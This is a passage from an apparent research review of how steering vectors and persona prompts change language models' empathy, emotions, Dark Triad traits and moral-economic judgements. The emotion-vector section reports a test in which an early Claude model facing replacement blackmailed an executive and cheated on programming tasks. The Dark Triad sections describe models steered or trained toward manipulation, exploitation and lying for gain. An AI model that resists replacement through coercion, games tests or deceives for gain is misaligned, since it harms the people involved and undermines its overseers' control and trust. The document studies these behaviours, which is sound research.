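A better explanation is that the example replies mixed the three parts. If replies that ask questions also tend to contain less sympathy, the exploration vector will include a lack of sympathy. Ha and colleagues tested this on Llama by choosing examples in which the high and low groups had identical scores on the two parts that weren't the target. The exploration vector still raised exploration by 0.61, compared with 0.68 for a vector from unmatched examples, but it lowered emotional reactions by only 0.05 instead of 0.12. The cosine between the emotional reaction and interpretation vectors went from −0.40 to −0.12, and between the exploration and interpretation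 vectors from −0.41 to −0.14.

Unrelated directions would have cosines of about that size if activations in the middle of Llama vary along only 59 dimensions, as Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated. Most of the apparent conflict between the parts of empathy therefore came from how people happen to write supportive replies. This was a single run on one model, but it is the paper's most useful result for studying entanglement.

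Ha and colleagues also tried to remove the overlap afterwards, by projecting the other two vectors out of each one. On Llama, the exploration vector kept 84% of its effect and the interpretation vector only 50%. The cleaned vectors still overlapped, but with the sign reversed: exploration and interpretation had a cosine of +0.45. This reversal is a result of the projection, not evidence that the two traits support each other. Suppose u and w have length 1 and a cosine of −0.45. Subtracting from u the part along w gives u + 0.45w, and subtracting from w the part along u gives w + 0.45u. Each result is at right angles to the *original* version of the other vector, but the cosine between the two results is +0.45.

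### Telling a model to be empathetic

Many studies change a model's empathy with a persona prompt instead of a vector. Ha and colleagues compared the two methods by telling each model that it was, for example, an empathetic person, a cynical person or an engineer. On Llama, the empathetic persona raised the emotional-reaction score by 0.175 compared with a plain "person", and the cynical one lowered it by 0.55. Yet the three empathy directions together accounted for only about 3% of the squared length of the change in activations.

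So a persona prompt mostly changes activations in directions that these vectors don't cover. The other 97% of the change isn't all empathy, because a cynical persona also affects vocabulary, humour and much else. The measurements were mismatched too, since the vectors came from the last token of a reply and the persona shifts were averages over the whole reply. Three random directions within a 59-dimensional space would capture about 5% of a random shift in that space, so the 3% found here doesn't indicate any special connection.

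Results from one method may not carry over to the other. Even if a cynical persona makes a model keep more money, we can't conclude that subtracting an emotional-reaction vector would do the same.

### How much steering can change

Steering can raise a model's empathy score without making the model much more empathetic. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) compares the effect of steering with the normal gap in affective scores between replies to emotional prompts and replies to factual ones. In Qwen 2.5-7B, that gap is 1.10 points on EPITOME's scale from 0 to 2. Adding a strong affective-empathy vector raised Qwen's score by 0.29, or 26% of the gap. The score rose by 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 in Gemma-2-9B, or 8% and 4% of those models' own gaps. Steering Gemma up to three times as strongly produced different replies, but they didn't score noticeably higher.

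The affective direction was easy to detect in all three models, even after Jisun corrected for differences that a separate text-embedding model could detect from the wording. Detection is therefore a poor guide to how well steering will work, as it was for risk-taking in Yap's experiment. The effect in Qwen was at least specific to the affective vector. A vector for cognitive empathy didn't raise the affective score, and twelve random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects.

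Cognitive empathy was hard to measure. Before interpreting any failure to steer, Jisun checked whether each measure could detect an expected difference. The classifier gave Qwen the same average interpretation score for emotional and factual prompts. It never predicted the middle score in a test on 617 replies, and it couldn't reliably distinguish equally warm replies that differed in how much understanding of the person they showed. Two language models acting as judges also agreed only weakly about cognitive empathy. Steering toward it had no visible effect, but a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed with such an insensitive measure.

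This also casts doubt on the interpretation scores in Ha and colleagues' experiment, which came from the same type of classifier. The classifier gave Llama's unsteered replies an average of 0.46 out of 2 for interpretation, while GPT-5-mini, following the same rating instructions, gave them 1.875. The higher score may be more accurate. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) found that language models did well on standard psychological tests of cognitive empathy but scored below people on affective empathy. If models' replies already show nearly as much understanding as the scale allows, steering can't raise their interpretation scores much.

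Ablation gave a clearer result in one model. When Jisun removed the cognitive direction from Gemma at every layer, the classifier's interpretation score fell from 0.31 to 0.11, a drop as large as the natural difference between emotional and factual prompts. The replies also shrank from 100 words to 66, but the drop in score remained after adjusting for length. Gemma therefore seems to use this direction, even though adding more of it has no measurable effect.

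Nobody knows whether readers would notice any of these changes. Jisun asked six volunteers to compare pairs of replies, including some written to differ clearly in warmth. The volunteers picked the warmer reply in only 23 of 42 of those cases, so we can't rely on them to judge subtler differences.

Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, had more success with human raters. They argue against steering everywhere at once, as most methods do. They looked for the layers and tokens that most affected whether Llama-3.1-8B completed a sentence such as "The floods destroyed entire villages. That's…" with "devastating" or with something callous. For empathy, these were layers 2 and 3 and the last 15 tokens of the prompt. Raters gave single replies steered at these locations an average of 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.76 for steering at all layers and tokens, 2.54 without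 steering, and 2.20 for a written instruction.

Steering at all layers was a weak competitor because it added a vector from one early layer to every other layer, where the same vector may not represent the same thing. The gains in longer conversations are also weak evidence for steering. The share of positive messages rose from 33% to about 78% when both sides were steered, but it rose just as much when neither side was. Some steered replies were warm but didn't make sense. For example, when one person said they were sledding with their roommates, the model replied that it was so happy to hear that and that they had grown into an amazing person.

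The same study is one of the few to look at both empathy and money. Chebrolu and colleagues built separate vectors for bargaining from examples of counter-offers and polite negotiation, then used them on Craigslist conversations between buyers and sellers. Steering changed the model's language far more than the prices. The model made more indirect requests and was less blunt, but the average price improvement was 0.52%, compared with 0.40% when the model only received an instruction, a difference of 24 cents on a $200 bicycle. They tested each vector only in its own domain, so the results don't show whether the empathy vector would have changed the prices.

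### Emotion vectors that change conduct

The best evidence that a vector of this kind can change a model's behaviour comes from a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main ways in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

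To test whether these vectors affect preferences, they asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or being trusted with something important, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that was previously chosen half the time would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated closely with how strongly that vector had predicted preferences in the unmodified model (r = 0.85).

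These choices had no price attached, and the steering vector was applied only to the words describing one option. It may have just made that option sound more pleasant, which is different from testing how a general blissful state affects the model's choices.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a test in which the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of these scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector increased that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it. The two vectors had the same effects on how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it could not otherwise pass.

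Strengthening an emotion did not always produce more of the same behaviour. A moderate push toward anger increased blackmail, but a strong one led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Tone was also an unreliable guide to conduct. When the researchers reduced calm, the model cheated more, with outbursts in capital letters. Increasing desperation raised cheating by as much, but the model's prose was sometimes composed and methodical, so someone who checked only the wording would have missed the change. For empathy, the opposite risk is that the wording changes while the conduct stays the same.

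It is less certain that these vectors represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that they may represent the situations that tend to produce an emotion. Stories about desperate characters usually involve few options and little time. Adding the desperation vector might therefore lead the model to treat its own situation as having no good way out, and so to resort to blackmail. The vector changes the model's behaviour under either interpretation. The same ambiguity would apply to an empathy vector built from stories, which could represent compassion or just the presence of someone in need.

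### From empathy to giving

None of this shows that a more empathetic model gives away more money. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing features tied to emotion words had almost no effect on Llama's gifts. Sun and Zhang's altruism vector made Qwen use the word "kind" more often, but that is an effect of generosity on language, and there may be no effect in the other direction.

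Other researchers have steered models toward emotions and then measured giving. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) reports that steering Qwen3-4B toward sadness, with either a prompt or a steering vector, reliably increased its gifts in the Dictator Game. The researchers chose this test because some human experiments have found the same effect. *MetaSteer* (2026) tests how steering toward anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness affects play in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games. In *Social Priors* (2026), stronger steering along emotion directions produced larger shifts in trust game transfers.

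Sadness differs from empathy, though, because a dictator can be sad without responding to how the recipient feels. The effect may also not be specific to sadness. When Tak and colleagues asked the model how much assistance to give welfare recipients, vectors for sadness and for anger both raised the amount, whereas in people anger lowers it. Without steering, Qwen3 mostly chose the option with the highest expected payoff. If unsteered Qwen3 also keeps most of the money in the Dictator Game, almost any disturbance could make it more generous.

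A direct test would add an empathy vector while the model decides whether to pay to benefit someone else. The vector should come from supportive replies that never mention money, with matched examples to separate warmth from understanding. Cadile's scenarios would suit this test if a model collecting coins had to give up a varying number of them to stop the harassment. If the unsteered model pays up to 10 coins and the steered model pays up to 30, empathy has changed the trade-off. A steered model that expresses more concern for the victim but still pays at most 10 has changed only in its language.

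The test would also need a version in which giving up the coins helps nobody. If the model still gives them up, it is no longer pursuing the task, which is the same problem Cadile's vector has. The test should also include an ordinary Dictator Game with an anonymous stranger. A model that resembled people would respond more to the affective vector than to the cognitive one, and mostly when there is a visible victim.

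None of these studies included such a test. The materials for one already exist for Qwen 2.5-7B, the only model that Cadile, Ha and colleagues, Jisun, and Sun and Zhang all steered. Qwen also suits the test because its gifts have plenty of room to rise and its affective score responded to steering far more than Gemma's did. Researchers could just as easily run the test in reverse, by adding Sun and Zhang's altruism vector while Qwen replies to someone in distress and scoring the warmth of the reply.

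## What a more callous model keeps and what it loses

Making a model less empathetic is another way to test for entanglement. A model that stops caring about people might also start to exploit them, lie to them, or get worse at recognizing what they feel. Two studies from 2026 tried this using the Dark Triad, psychologists' name for three related personality traits: Machiavellianism (cynical, calculated manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse). Ordinary people have these traits to varying degrees, and a high score isn't a diagnosis.

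The Dark Triad suits the question because it combines self-interest with coldness. It also has some connection to how people play money games. *Take the Money and Run* reviews several experiments in which people with stronger psychopathic traits cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Cold but perceptive people

In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, Shukla and Upadhyay (2025) pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found only partial support for the idea that people high in these traits, like the con artist, have low affective empathy but intact cognitive empathy. The table gives the average correlations.

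| | Affective empathy | Cognitive empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | −0.13 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Machiavellianism | −0.29 | −0.09 |
| Psychopathy | −0.35 | −0.23 |

Affective empathy is lower with all three traits. Cognitive empathy holds up better, but people with stronger psychopathic traits report noticeably less of it.

People with stronger psychopathic traits may underrate how well they understand others. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, Utanğaç and Lander (2026) gave 227 people a questionnaire and a test of identifying emotions in photographs. Those with stronger psychopathic traits rated their own understanding of others lower, but the traits were unrelated to test scores. Self-ratings are a poor guide to this ability in general. *Measures of empathy and compassion* cites a meta-analysis of 85 studies in which self-ratings explained only about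 1% of the variation in performance on behavioural tests.

### Steering toward the Dark Triad

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than those in most of the empathy experiments. They had the model respond twice to each of 140 statements from four Dark Triad questionnaires, in two or three sentences each time. It responded once as a Machiavellian person who exploits and deceives without remorse, and once as a kind person who values honesty, cooperation and empathy. They then looked for the SAE features whose activity differed most between the two sets of responses.

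They steered with the top three features, labeled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". When they repeated the search with 15 handwritten scenarios, the manipulation feature came first again, but only two of the top five dark features were the same.

The steered model answered five sets of questions:

- a 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire that shares its subject, but not its purpose, with the 140 statements
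- a 36-item empathy questionnaire
- 12 short situations, such as whether to claim credit for a team's work
- 20 moral dilemmas
- six rounds of a game in which the model could lie for gain

For comparison, Berg and Lulla also steered the model with three features they found by searching the labels for keywords. Separately, they told the unsteered model to be deeply Machiavellian. All scores in the table run from 1 to 5.

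| | Unsteered | Three contrast features | Three keyword features | Machiavellian prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Triad questionnaire | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.96 | 4.66 |
| Dark choices in 12 situations | 1.38 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 4.83 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Enjoyment of others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.93 | 4.42 |
| Caring and wanting to help | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.83 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.92 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 4.27 |

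With the contrast features, the model became much more callous and somewhat readier to take advantage of people. Its scores rose from 2 to 4 for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work. They rose from 2 to 3.6 for letting a useful misunderstanding stand, and from 2 to 3.4 for retaliating after a public insult. These four account for about three-quarters of the total increase across the 12 situations.

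Berg and Lulla report the increase in dark choices as an effect size of 10.62, which is enormous. In psychology, 0.8 already counts as large. The number is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the results within each condition:

d = 0.77 / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

The spread is tiny because each condition consists of five runs of the same model on the same 12 questions. It measures only how much the model's answers vary by chance between runs, not how they would vary with other situations or wordings. The increase of 0.77 is about a fifth of the distance from the unsteered score to the top of the scale, which gives a better idea of its size.

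The choice of settings probably also inflated the effect. Berg and Lulla chose the number of features and the strength of the push by trying several combinations on the Dark Triad questionnaire and the 12 situations, the same tests they then used to measure the result. With five features at the same strength, the model failed to give a usable answer to nine of the 12 situations, so the chosen setting may have been close to the point where the model breaks down.

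A partly confused model could produce some of these results. Random answers from 1 to 5 would average 3, and steering moved the scores for dark choices, enjoyment of suffering, caring and cognitive empathy toward 3. But confusion can't be the whole explanation, because callousness rose past 3 to 3.73, two of the situations reached 4, and others stayed at exactly 1. Steering with the keyword features at the same nominal strength also left the 12 situations almost unchanged, though random features would have been a better control.

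### How intact was cognitive empathy?

Berg and Lulla describe cognitive empathy as intact under steering, but it fell from 3.92 to 3.50. By their formula, that is an effect size of about 10, nearly the same as for the dark choices, so effect sizes don't justify calling one change dramatic and the other modest. But callousness rose by 1.96 points while cognitive empathy fell by 0.42, so steering affected concern for others far more than it affected the model's account of how well it understands them.

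The decline in cognitive empathy was also very regular, from 4.42 when Berg and Lulla pushed away from the three features to 3.92 without steering, 3.67 with a weak push toward them, and 3.50 with the full push. The dark features and cognitive empathy therefore seem somewhat entangled. Callousness changed less regularly, because it also rose slightly, to 2.10, when they pushed away from the features.

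A small fall in cognitive empathy is arguably closer to the human pattern than no change, given the correlations for psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But a resemblance on one questionnaire is weak evidence that steering reproduces human psychology. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered 14 models along the Big Five traits and found that the traits moved together in different patterns from those psychologists expect in people.

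The questionnaire also asks the model to rate its own ability, which people do badly. A steered model might describe itself as less perceptive because that fits a cold character, while still reading emotions as well as before. The reverse is equally possible. Berg and Lulla could have checked by giving the steered model standard tests of cognitive empathy, which have right and wrong answers. Williams and Rosman found that language models do well on these tests.

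### Changing the description but not the choice

The keyword features were labeled "threats", "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian concepts". Steering with them raised the model's Dark Triad score by 0.40 and its callousness by 1.23, but its choices in the 12 situations didn't become darker. Berg and Lulla conclude that such features change a model's self-reports but not its behavior.

This is plausible, and other steering experiments have also found a gap between detecting a trait and controlling it. The moral dilemmas fit this explanation less well. In half of them, harming someone brings little benefit, and the unsteered model endorsed harm in 20% of these. Steering towards the keyword features raised this to 46%, compared with 48% for the contrast features. But steering *away* from the contrast features also raised it, to 40%, so almost any disturbance to the model may change its answers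 to the dilemmas.

"Behaviour" also overstates what the 12 situations measured. The model was told it was taking a personality questionnaire and answered each one with a digit from 1 to 5, without having to do anything or give anything up.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, used tasks that are closer to real conduct. One tested whether a model would change its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed. Across 12 models, including Llama-3.3-70B, a prompt to be agreeable greatly raised self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often the models gave in. But in Berg and Lulla's experiment, the Machiavellian prompt raised dark choices almost to the maximum. Responses to their 12 situations therefore seem more like questionnaire answers than like behavior in Han and colleagues' tasks.

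The stated purpose of a test can also change the answers. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a scenario-based Dark Triad test framed as part of a job application or a court evaluation. Most models gave less dark answers when a good impression would help them and darker ones when a bad impression would, even though they weren't told to fake anything. A steering vector that changed how the model interprets the test could have a similar effect.

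### Are exploitation and deception separable?

Berg and Lulla claim that exploitation and deception depend on separate mechanisms. Two of the 12 situations involved deception: letting a colleague take the blame for something, and hiding a car's defect from a buyer. Both scored 1.00 with and without steering. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have made the model particularly resistant to lying, while leaving it easier to push toward exploitation and callousness.

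The two situations were already at the bottom of the scale before steering, which can hide a large change. Suppose steering lowers the probability of answering 1 from 99.9% to 95%. In log-odds, that is about twice the shift behind Qwen's jump in giving under the altruism vector, but there would still be about a 77% chance that all five runs answer 1.

Scores that started at the minimum could still rise, however. The Machiavellian prompt produced an average of 4.83 over the 12 situations, a total only two points below the maximum, so both deception situations must have risen to at least 3. The score for ignoring bullying also started at 1, but it rose to 2 when Berg and Lulla used the "acting without consequences" feature alone. The lack of any change in the two deception situations is therefore some evidence that they are harder to shift, though two situations are a small sample.

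The separate deception game provides no such evidence. The model sees how much two options, A and B, would pay it and another player, then recommends one to that player, who doesn't know the payoffs. The model gave the same answers without steering, with every kind of steering, and even with the Machiavellian prompt. When Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs between A and B, the model still recommended B. It apparently didn't use the payoffs, so its answers can't show whether it would lie for money.

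The categories are also a problem, because Berg and Lulla count some kinds of deception under other headings. They classify letting a misunderstanding stand because it benefits you as exploitation, and claiming credit for other people's work as grandiosity. Both increased sharply. In the moral dilemmas, steering also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Some kinds of deception therefore did increase, and the two that didn't may differ from the rest in being more obviously wrong.

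Berg and Lulla also tested each contrast feature alone. The manipulation feature increased exploitation in the 12 situations without affecting aggression or callousness. The "acting without consequences" feature had broader effects and slightly increased aggression. The feature for disregarding expectations didn't lead the model to endorse harm in any new dilemmas, but it pushed the model's existing endorsements to the top of the scale. Berg and Lulla take these differences as evidence that the Dark Triad consists of separate components in the model.

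These profiles rest on two or three questions per category. The rise in aggression, for instance, came from the insult question, where the average score went from 2.00 to 2.40, a total of two points over five runs. The claim that the features reinforce each other is wrong for the overall score. Separately, they raised it by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, which adds up to 0.85, but together they raised it by only 0.77. They may still reinforce each other on particular questions, since retaliation and letting a misunderstanding stand increased substantially only when the features were combined.

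Psychologists have a similar disagreement about people. Some think a single "dark core", often understood as a lack of empathy, accounts for all three traits. *Empathy at the Heart of Darkness* (Heym, Firth and colleagues, 2019) tested this by asking 301 people about indirect aggression, such as social exclusion and malicious jokes. Three separate traits fitted the data better than a common core, although the paper cites another study that reached the opposite conclusion. Studies using validated questionnaires with several hundred people haven't resolved the question, so a test of one model in 12 situations is unlikely to resolve it.

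### Training on a few dozen answers

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained models instead of steering them. They used seven models: four from OpenAI, two from Google, and Llama-3.3-70B. The training data consisted of questionnaire statements for Machiavellianism (36), narcissism (40) and psychopathy (64), minus some that OpenAI's rules excluded. Each statement was followed by the answer, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", that indicated more of the trait. Other copies of the models were trained on the opposite answers.

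The table shows averages across the models. Lulla and colleagues score enjoyment of others' suffering in reverse, so the table converts their figures to match Berg and Lulla's. Higher numbers mean greater coldness.

| Training | Enjoyment of others' suffering (1 to 5) | Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | Lies told for gain (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | 3.62 | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 3.61 | 3.63 | 1.43 |
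| Narcissism | 2.83 | 4.16 | 1.62 |
| Psychopathy | 3.11 | 3.84 | 1.53 |

As with steering, the models became much colder without a comparable loss of cognitive empathy. This time cognitive empathy didn't fall at all, and narcissistic training raised it. Lulla and colleagues also gave their questionnaires to 318 people, and those who scored higher on narcissism tended to report more cognitive empathy. Scores varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 1.33 for enjoyment of suffering after Machiavellian training, so some models probably changed far more than others.

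The number of lies increased, which seems to contradict Berg and Lulla. Both studies used a version of the same message game, but the models here started out lying about a third of the time on average, so there was plenty of room for change. Several training statements were also directly about lying. For example, the Machiavellian models learned to strongly disagree with the statement that there is no excuse for lying.

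But a model that chose its messages at random would tell 1.5 lies out of three, close to all the figures after training. It would also tell the truth 1.5 times in the three rounds where honesty helps the other player, and honesty there fell toward that number, from 2.41 to between 1.81 and 2.23. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models had become worse at following instructions, so some of the extra lies may be mistakes. The averages also don't show whether Llama, the only model in both studies, lied more. We can't yet tell whether deception is separate from the other dark traits.

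Random answers can't explain the empathy results so easily, because they would have lowered cognitive empathy toward 3.

### Whether self-interest brings coldness with it

In both studies, a broad push toward the Dark Triad made models more self-serving and less concerned about others, but changed their self-reported understanding of others much less. These results don't show that self-interest and coldness are entangled. Berg and Lulla's contrast included both traits from the start, because the dark character exploited people without remorse and its opposite valued empathy. The psychopathy training had the same problem. It taught models to disagree that they were soft-hearted or felt sorry for homeless people, so they naturally scored as colder afterwards.

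The Machiavellian training is more informative. Its 36 statements were about manipulation, money, power and distrust, and none mentioned pity, guilt or pleasure in another person's pain. Yet it increased the enjoyment of suffering more than the psychopathy training did, so a manipulative kind of self-interest did spill over into coldness. This may have happened more easily because Lulla and colleagues instructed the model to simulate a personality profile. A model that recognises the profile from the questionnaire could fill in the missing traits from what it has read about such people.

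Steering also provides some evidence that callousness and exploitation can change separately. The keyword features made Llama describe itself as more callous without making its choices more exploitative. The manipulation feature made its choices more exploitative without changing its answers in the callousness situations, but Berg and Lulla didn't report empathy questionnaire scores for single features, so we don't know whether it changed those.

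Neither study used a Dictator Game or any other task that measures how much a model will give up for someone else. Self-interest in these studies nearly always involves wronging another person, by taking credit, breaking trust or causing harm, whereas the purchasing agent only has to give more weight to its own side's price. The results give good reason to expect coldness from an agent that engineers have made manipulative, but much less reason to expect it from one that only bargains harder.

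## Whether moral judgement leaks into prices, values and politics

Suppose the purchasing agent learns that a supplier lied about a delivery, and then has to estimate what the supplier's warehouse shelving is worth. The lie has no bearing on the shelving's value, so if it lowers the estimate, moral judgement has leaked into a judgement about money, even though no one has steered the agent or trained it further.

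### Good deeds and expensive watches

Cho and colleagues tested whether moral judgement leaks into price ratings in more than 30 models, using their 68 sentences that pair good, neutral and bad deeds with cheap or expensive objects. In some sentences, the narrator notices a nurse's watch while donating a kidney to a stranger, and the watch costs $25, $450, $7,500 or $39,500 depending on the sentence. In others, the narrator sells counterfeit cancer medicine next to a wall clock. People's moral ratings of the actions barely correlated with the objects' retail prices (0.05), so the morality of the action should not affect the ratings of a model that rates prices well.

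The models rated the price of each object on a scale from −10 (near $0) to +10 ($1,000,000 or more), and separately rated the morality of each action. The table shows the correlation of each model's price ratings with its own moral ratings and with the log of the retail price. The last two columns show the correlation with moral ratings when the researchers added a definition of economic value to the prompt, and when they told the model to reason step by step first.

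| Model | Morality | Retail price | Morality, with definition | Morality, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.95 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.00 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |

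Morality accounts for 53% of the variation in Qwen 2.5 7B's price ratings, and the actual price for only 9%. Morality doesn't leak into the price ratings of the strongest models in the study, partly for an arithmetic reason. Morality and price are unrelated in these sentences, so the squares of their correlations with a model's ratings can't add up to more than 1. If the ratings have a correlation of 0.95 with price, their correlation with morality can be at most about 0.31. But poor knowledge of prices doesn't always produce a leak. GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with price, and none with morality.

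Size doesn't explain the differences either. Parameter count was almost uncorrelated with the strength of the leak (−0.08), and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B showed almost no leak (0.05), although it is smaller than OLMo. This is probably partly because GPT-OSS normally reasons before it answers.

Price had almost no effect on the moral ratings, which correlated at 0.97 or higher with people's ratings in nearly every model. However, the sentences made such an effect unlikely, because the action is the main event and the object is a background detail. A kidney donation is likely to affect the rating of a watch more than the watch affects the rating of the donation. A fairer comparison would include sentences about an expensive purchase with a minor good or bad deed in the background.

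Nobody asked people to rate the prices, so we don't know how large the leak would be in humans. Human ratings do exist for a similar test, in which Cho and colleagues added grammatical errors to descriptions of the same actions. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), while Qwen 2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. The model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to an ungrammatical one about paying for clean water projects.

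### Misreading the question

Ambiguity in the test probably causes some of the leak. The model has to rate each sentence "in terms of the value of the purchasable good", and "value" can also mean moral worth. Some sentences also contain more than one purchasable good. The counterfeit medicine is for sale as well as the clock, and in another sentence someone crashes into an ex-partner's car, which is parked next to the car the model should price. In both cases the wrongdoing makes the other object worth little, so a model that priced the wrong object would give a low rating that looked like a moral judgement.

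The leak was statistically significant in 19 models with the original prompt, and remained significant in five with the definition. The definition describes the market price of the object, "independent of any moral or emotional connotations", which is nearly an instruction not to make this mistake. Step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect, leaving four significant correlations. Weak leaks may remain in the other models, because with 68 sentences a correlation below about 0.24 isn't significant.

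With the original prompt, OLMo's price ratings were almost a copy of its moral ratings. The connection vanished when the prompt defined the term or gave a few examples, so OLMo seems to have misinterpreted the question. The price ratings of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B still tracked their moral ratings even with a clear definition, so these models may be unable to separate the two in this task.

In those two models, price ratings follow how pleasant an event is as well as how moral it is. Cho and colleagues also wrote sentences about pleasant and unpleasant events with no moral content, such as the first warm morning after a long winter, or a grinding noise that goes on all night. Qwen's price ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with pleasantness, higher than the 0.73 for morality. The correlation with pleasantness was 0.83 for Gemma 3 4B, and 0.49 for GPT-5.4 nano, also slightly higher than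 for morality. These models apparently rate a wall clock as cheaper if something annoying happens beneath it. In Qwen 2.5 72B and OLMo, pleasantness had little effect (correlations of 0.11 and 0.06).

Cho and colleagues tried to separate morality from pleasantness in Qwen 2.5 7B by adding unpleasant details to good deeds and pleasant ones to bad deeds. After they adjusted for pleasantness, morality still correlated with the price ratings at 0.46. The smaller Qwen's price ratings therefore seem to be affected both by a general sense that a sentence is good or bad and by morality in particular.

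### What happens when the moral direction is flipped

Cho and colleagues looked for the leak inside the models. They built a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions, and a price direction from expensive things, such as a private island, and cheap things, such as a paper airplane. They then measured where the 68 sentences fell along each direction.

The two sets of positions were correlated, but the sign depended on the layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B the correlation was 0.37 at layer 9 and −0.80 at layer 17. The middle layers therefore placed good deeds toward the cheap end of the price direction, although in its answers the model treated objects as more expensive when the deed was good. A price direction rebuilt without brand names had a correlation of 0.78 with the moral direction at layer 27, close to the output. This fits the answers better, but it is the highest value from any layer, and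 picking the highest of many values exaggerates the overlap.

The ablation experiment gives better evidence that moral information affects price ratings. Flipping Qwen's reading along the moral direction raised the correlation between its price ratings and retail prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, while the correlation between its moral ratings and human ratings fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The same change also improved price ratings in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral Small.

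It is a little strange that a flip should help. Suppose a model's price rating is p + 0.5m, where p is the correct answer and m is the morality of the action. Reversing m turns this into p − 0.5m, which is exactly as inaccurate as before. The flip can only help if it reverses part of the leak. If half of the moral influence passes through the direction and half takes other routes, the reversed half cancels the other half:

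p − 0.25m + 0.25m = p

This would fit a suggestion by Cho and colleagues that models may store morality in several redundant ways. It also means the improvement depends on cancelling the right amount. The experiment shows that moral information interferes with price judgements, but it doesn't show that the interference comes from a single direction that one could delete.

### A price is not a preference

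Cho and colleagues measured beliefs about market prices, not economic preferences, such as what a model would give up for itself or for anyone else. An appraiser can know that a watch sells for $7,500 without wanting it, and can be generous or selfish with the money from selling it. The leak of moral judgement into prices is therefore not evidence that morality and self-interest overlap.

A mistaken belief can still look like a preference in an agent's choices. Suppose the purchasing agent bids 90% of what it thinks a good is worth. If the supplier's lie lowers its estimate from $1,000 to $800, its bid falls from $900 to $720. Someone who sees only the bids might conclude that the agent is willing to risk a deal to punish dishonesty, although how it values its own and the supplier's payoffs hasn't changed. Researchers can distinguish the belief from a preference by asking for the agent's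 estimate as well as its bid. This problem doesn't arise in the standard Dictator Game because the payoffs are stated in dollars.

### The circle of values

Other studies look at values that are closer to social preferences. Many use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged basic human values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together in people, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Caring for friends and family (benevolence) is next to concern for everyone's welfare (universalism), and both are opposite power and achievement. Tradition and conformity are opposite independence and the search for excitement.

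*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the circle with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, and takes the cosine of the angle between two values as their predicted similarity. Caring for one's own group is one step from concern for equality and justice, which gives a predicted similarity of cos 18° = 0.95. Power over resources is ten steps from concern for equality and justice, which gives cos 180° = −1. If models followed this pattern, steering a model toward valuing power over resources would reduce its concern for equality and justice.

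### Steering toward care

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In people, care and fairness tend to go together, as do the other three, which are also associated with political conservatism.

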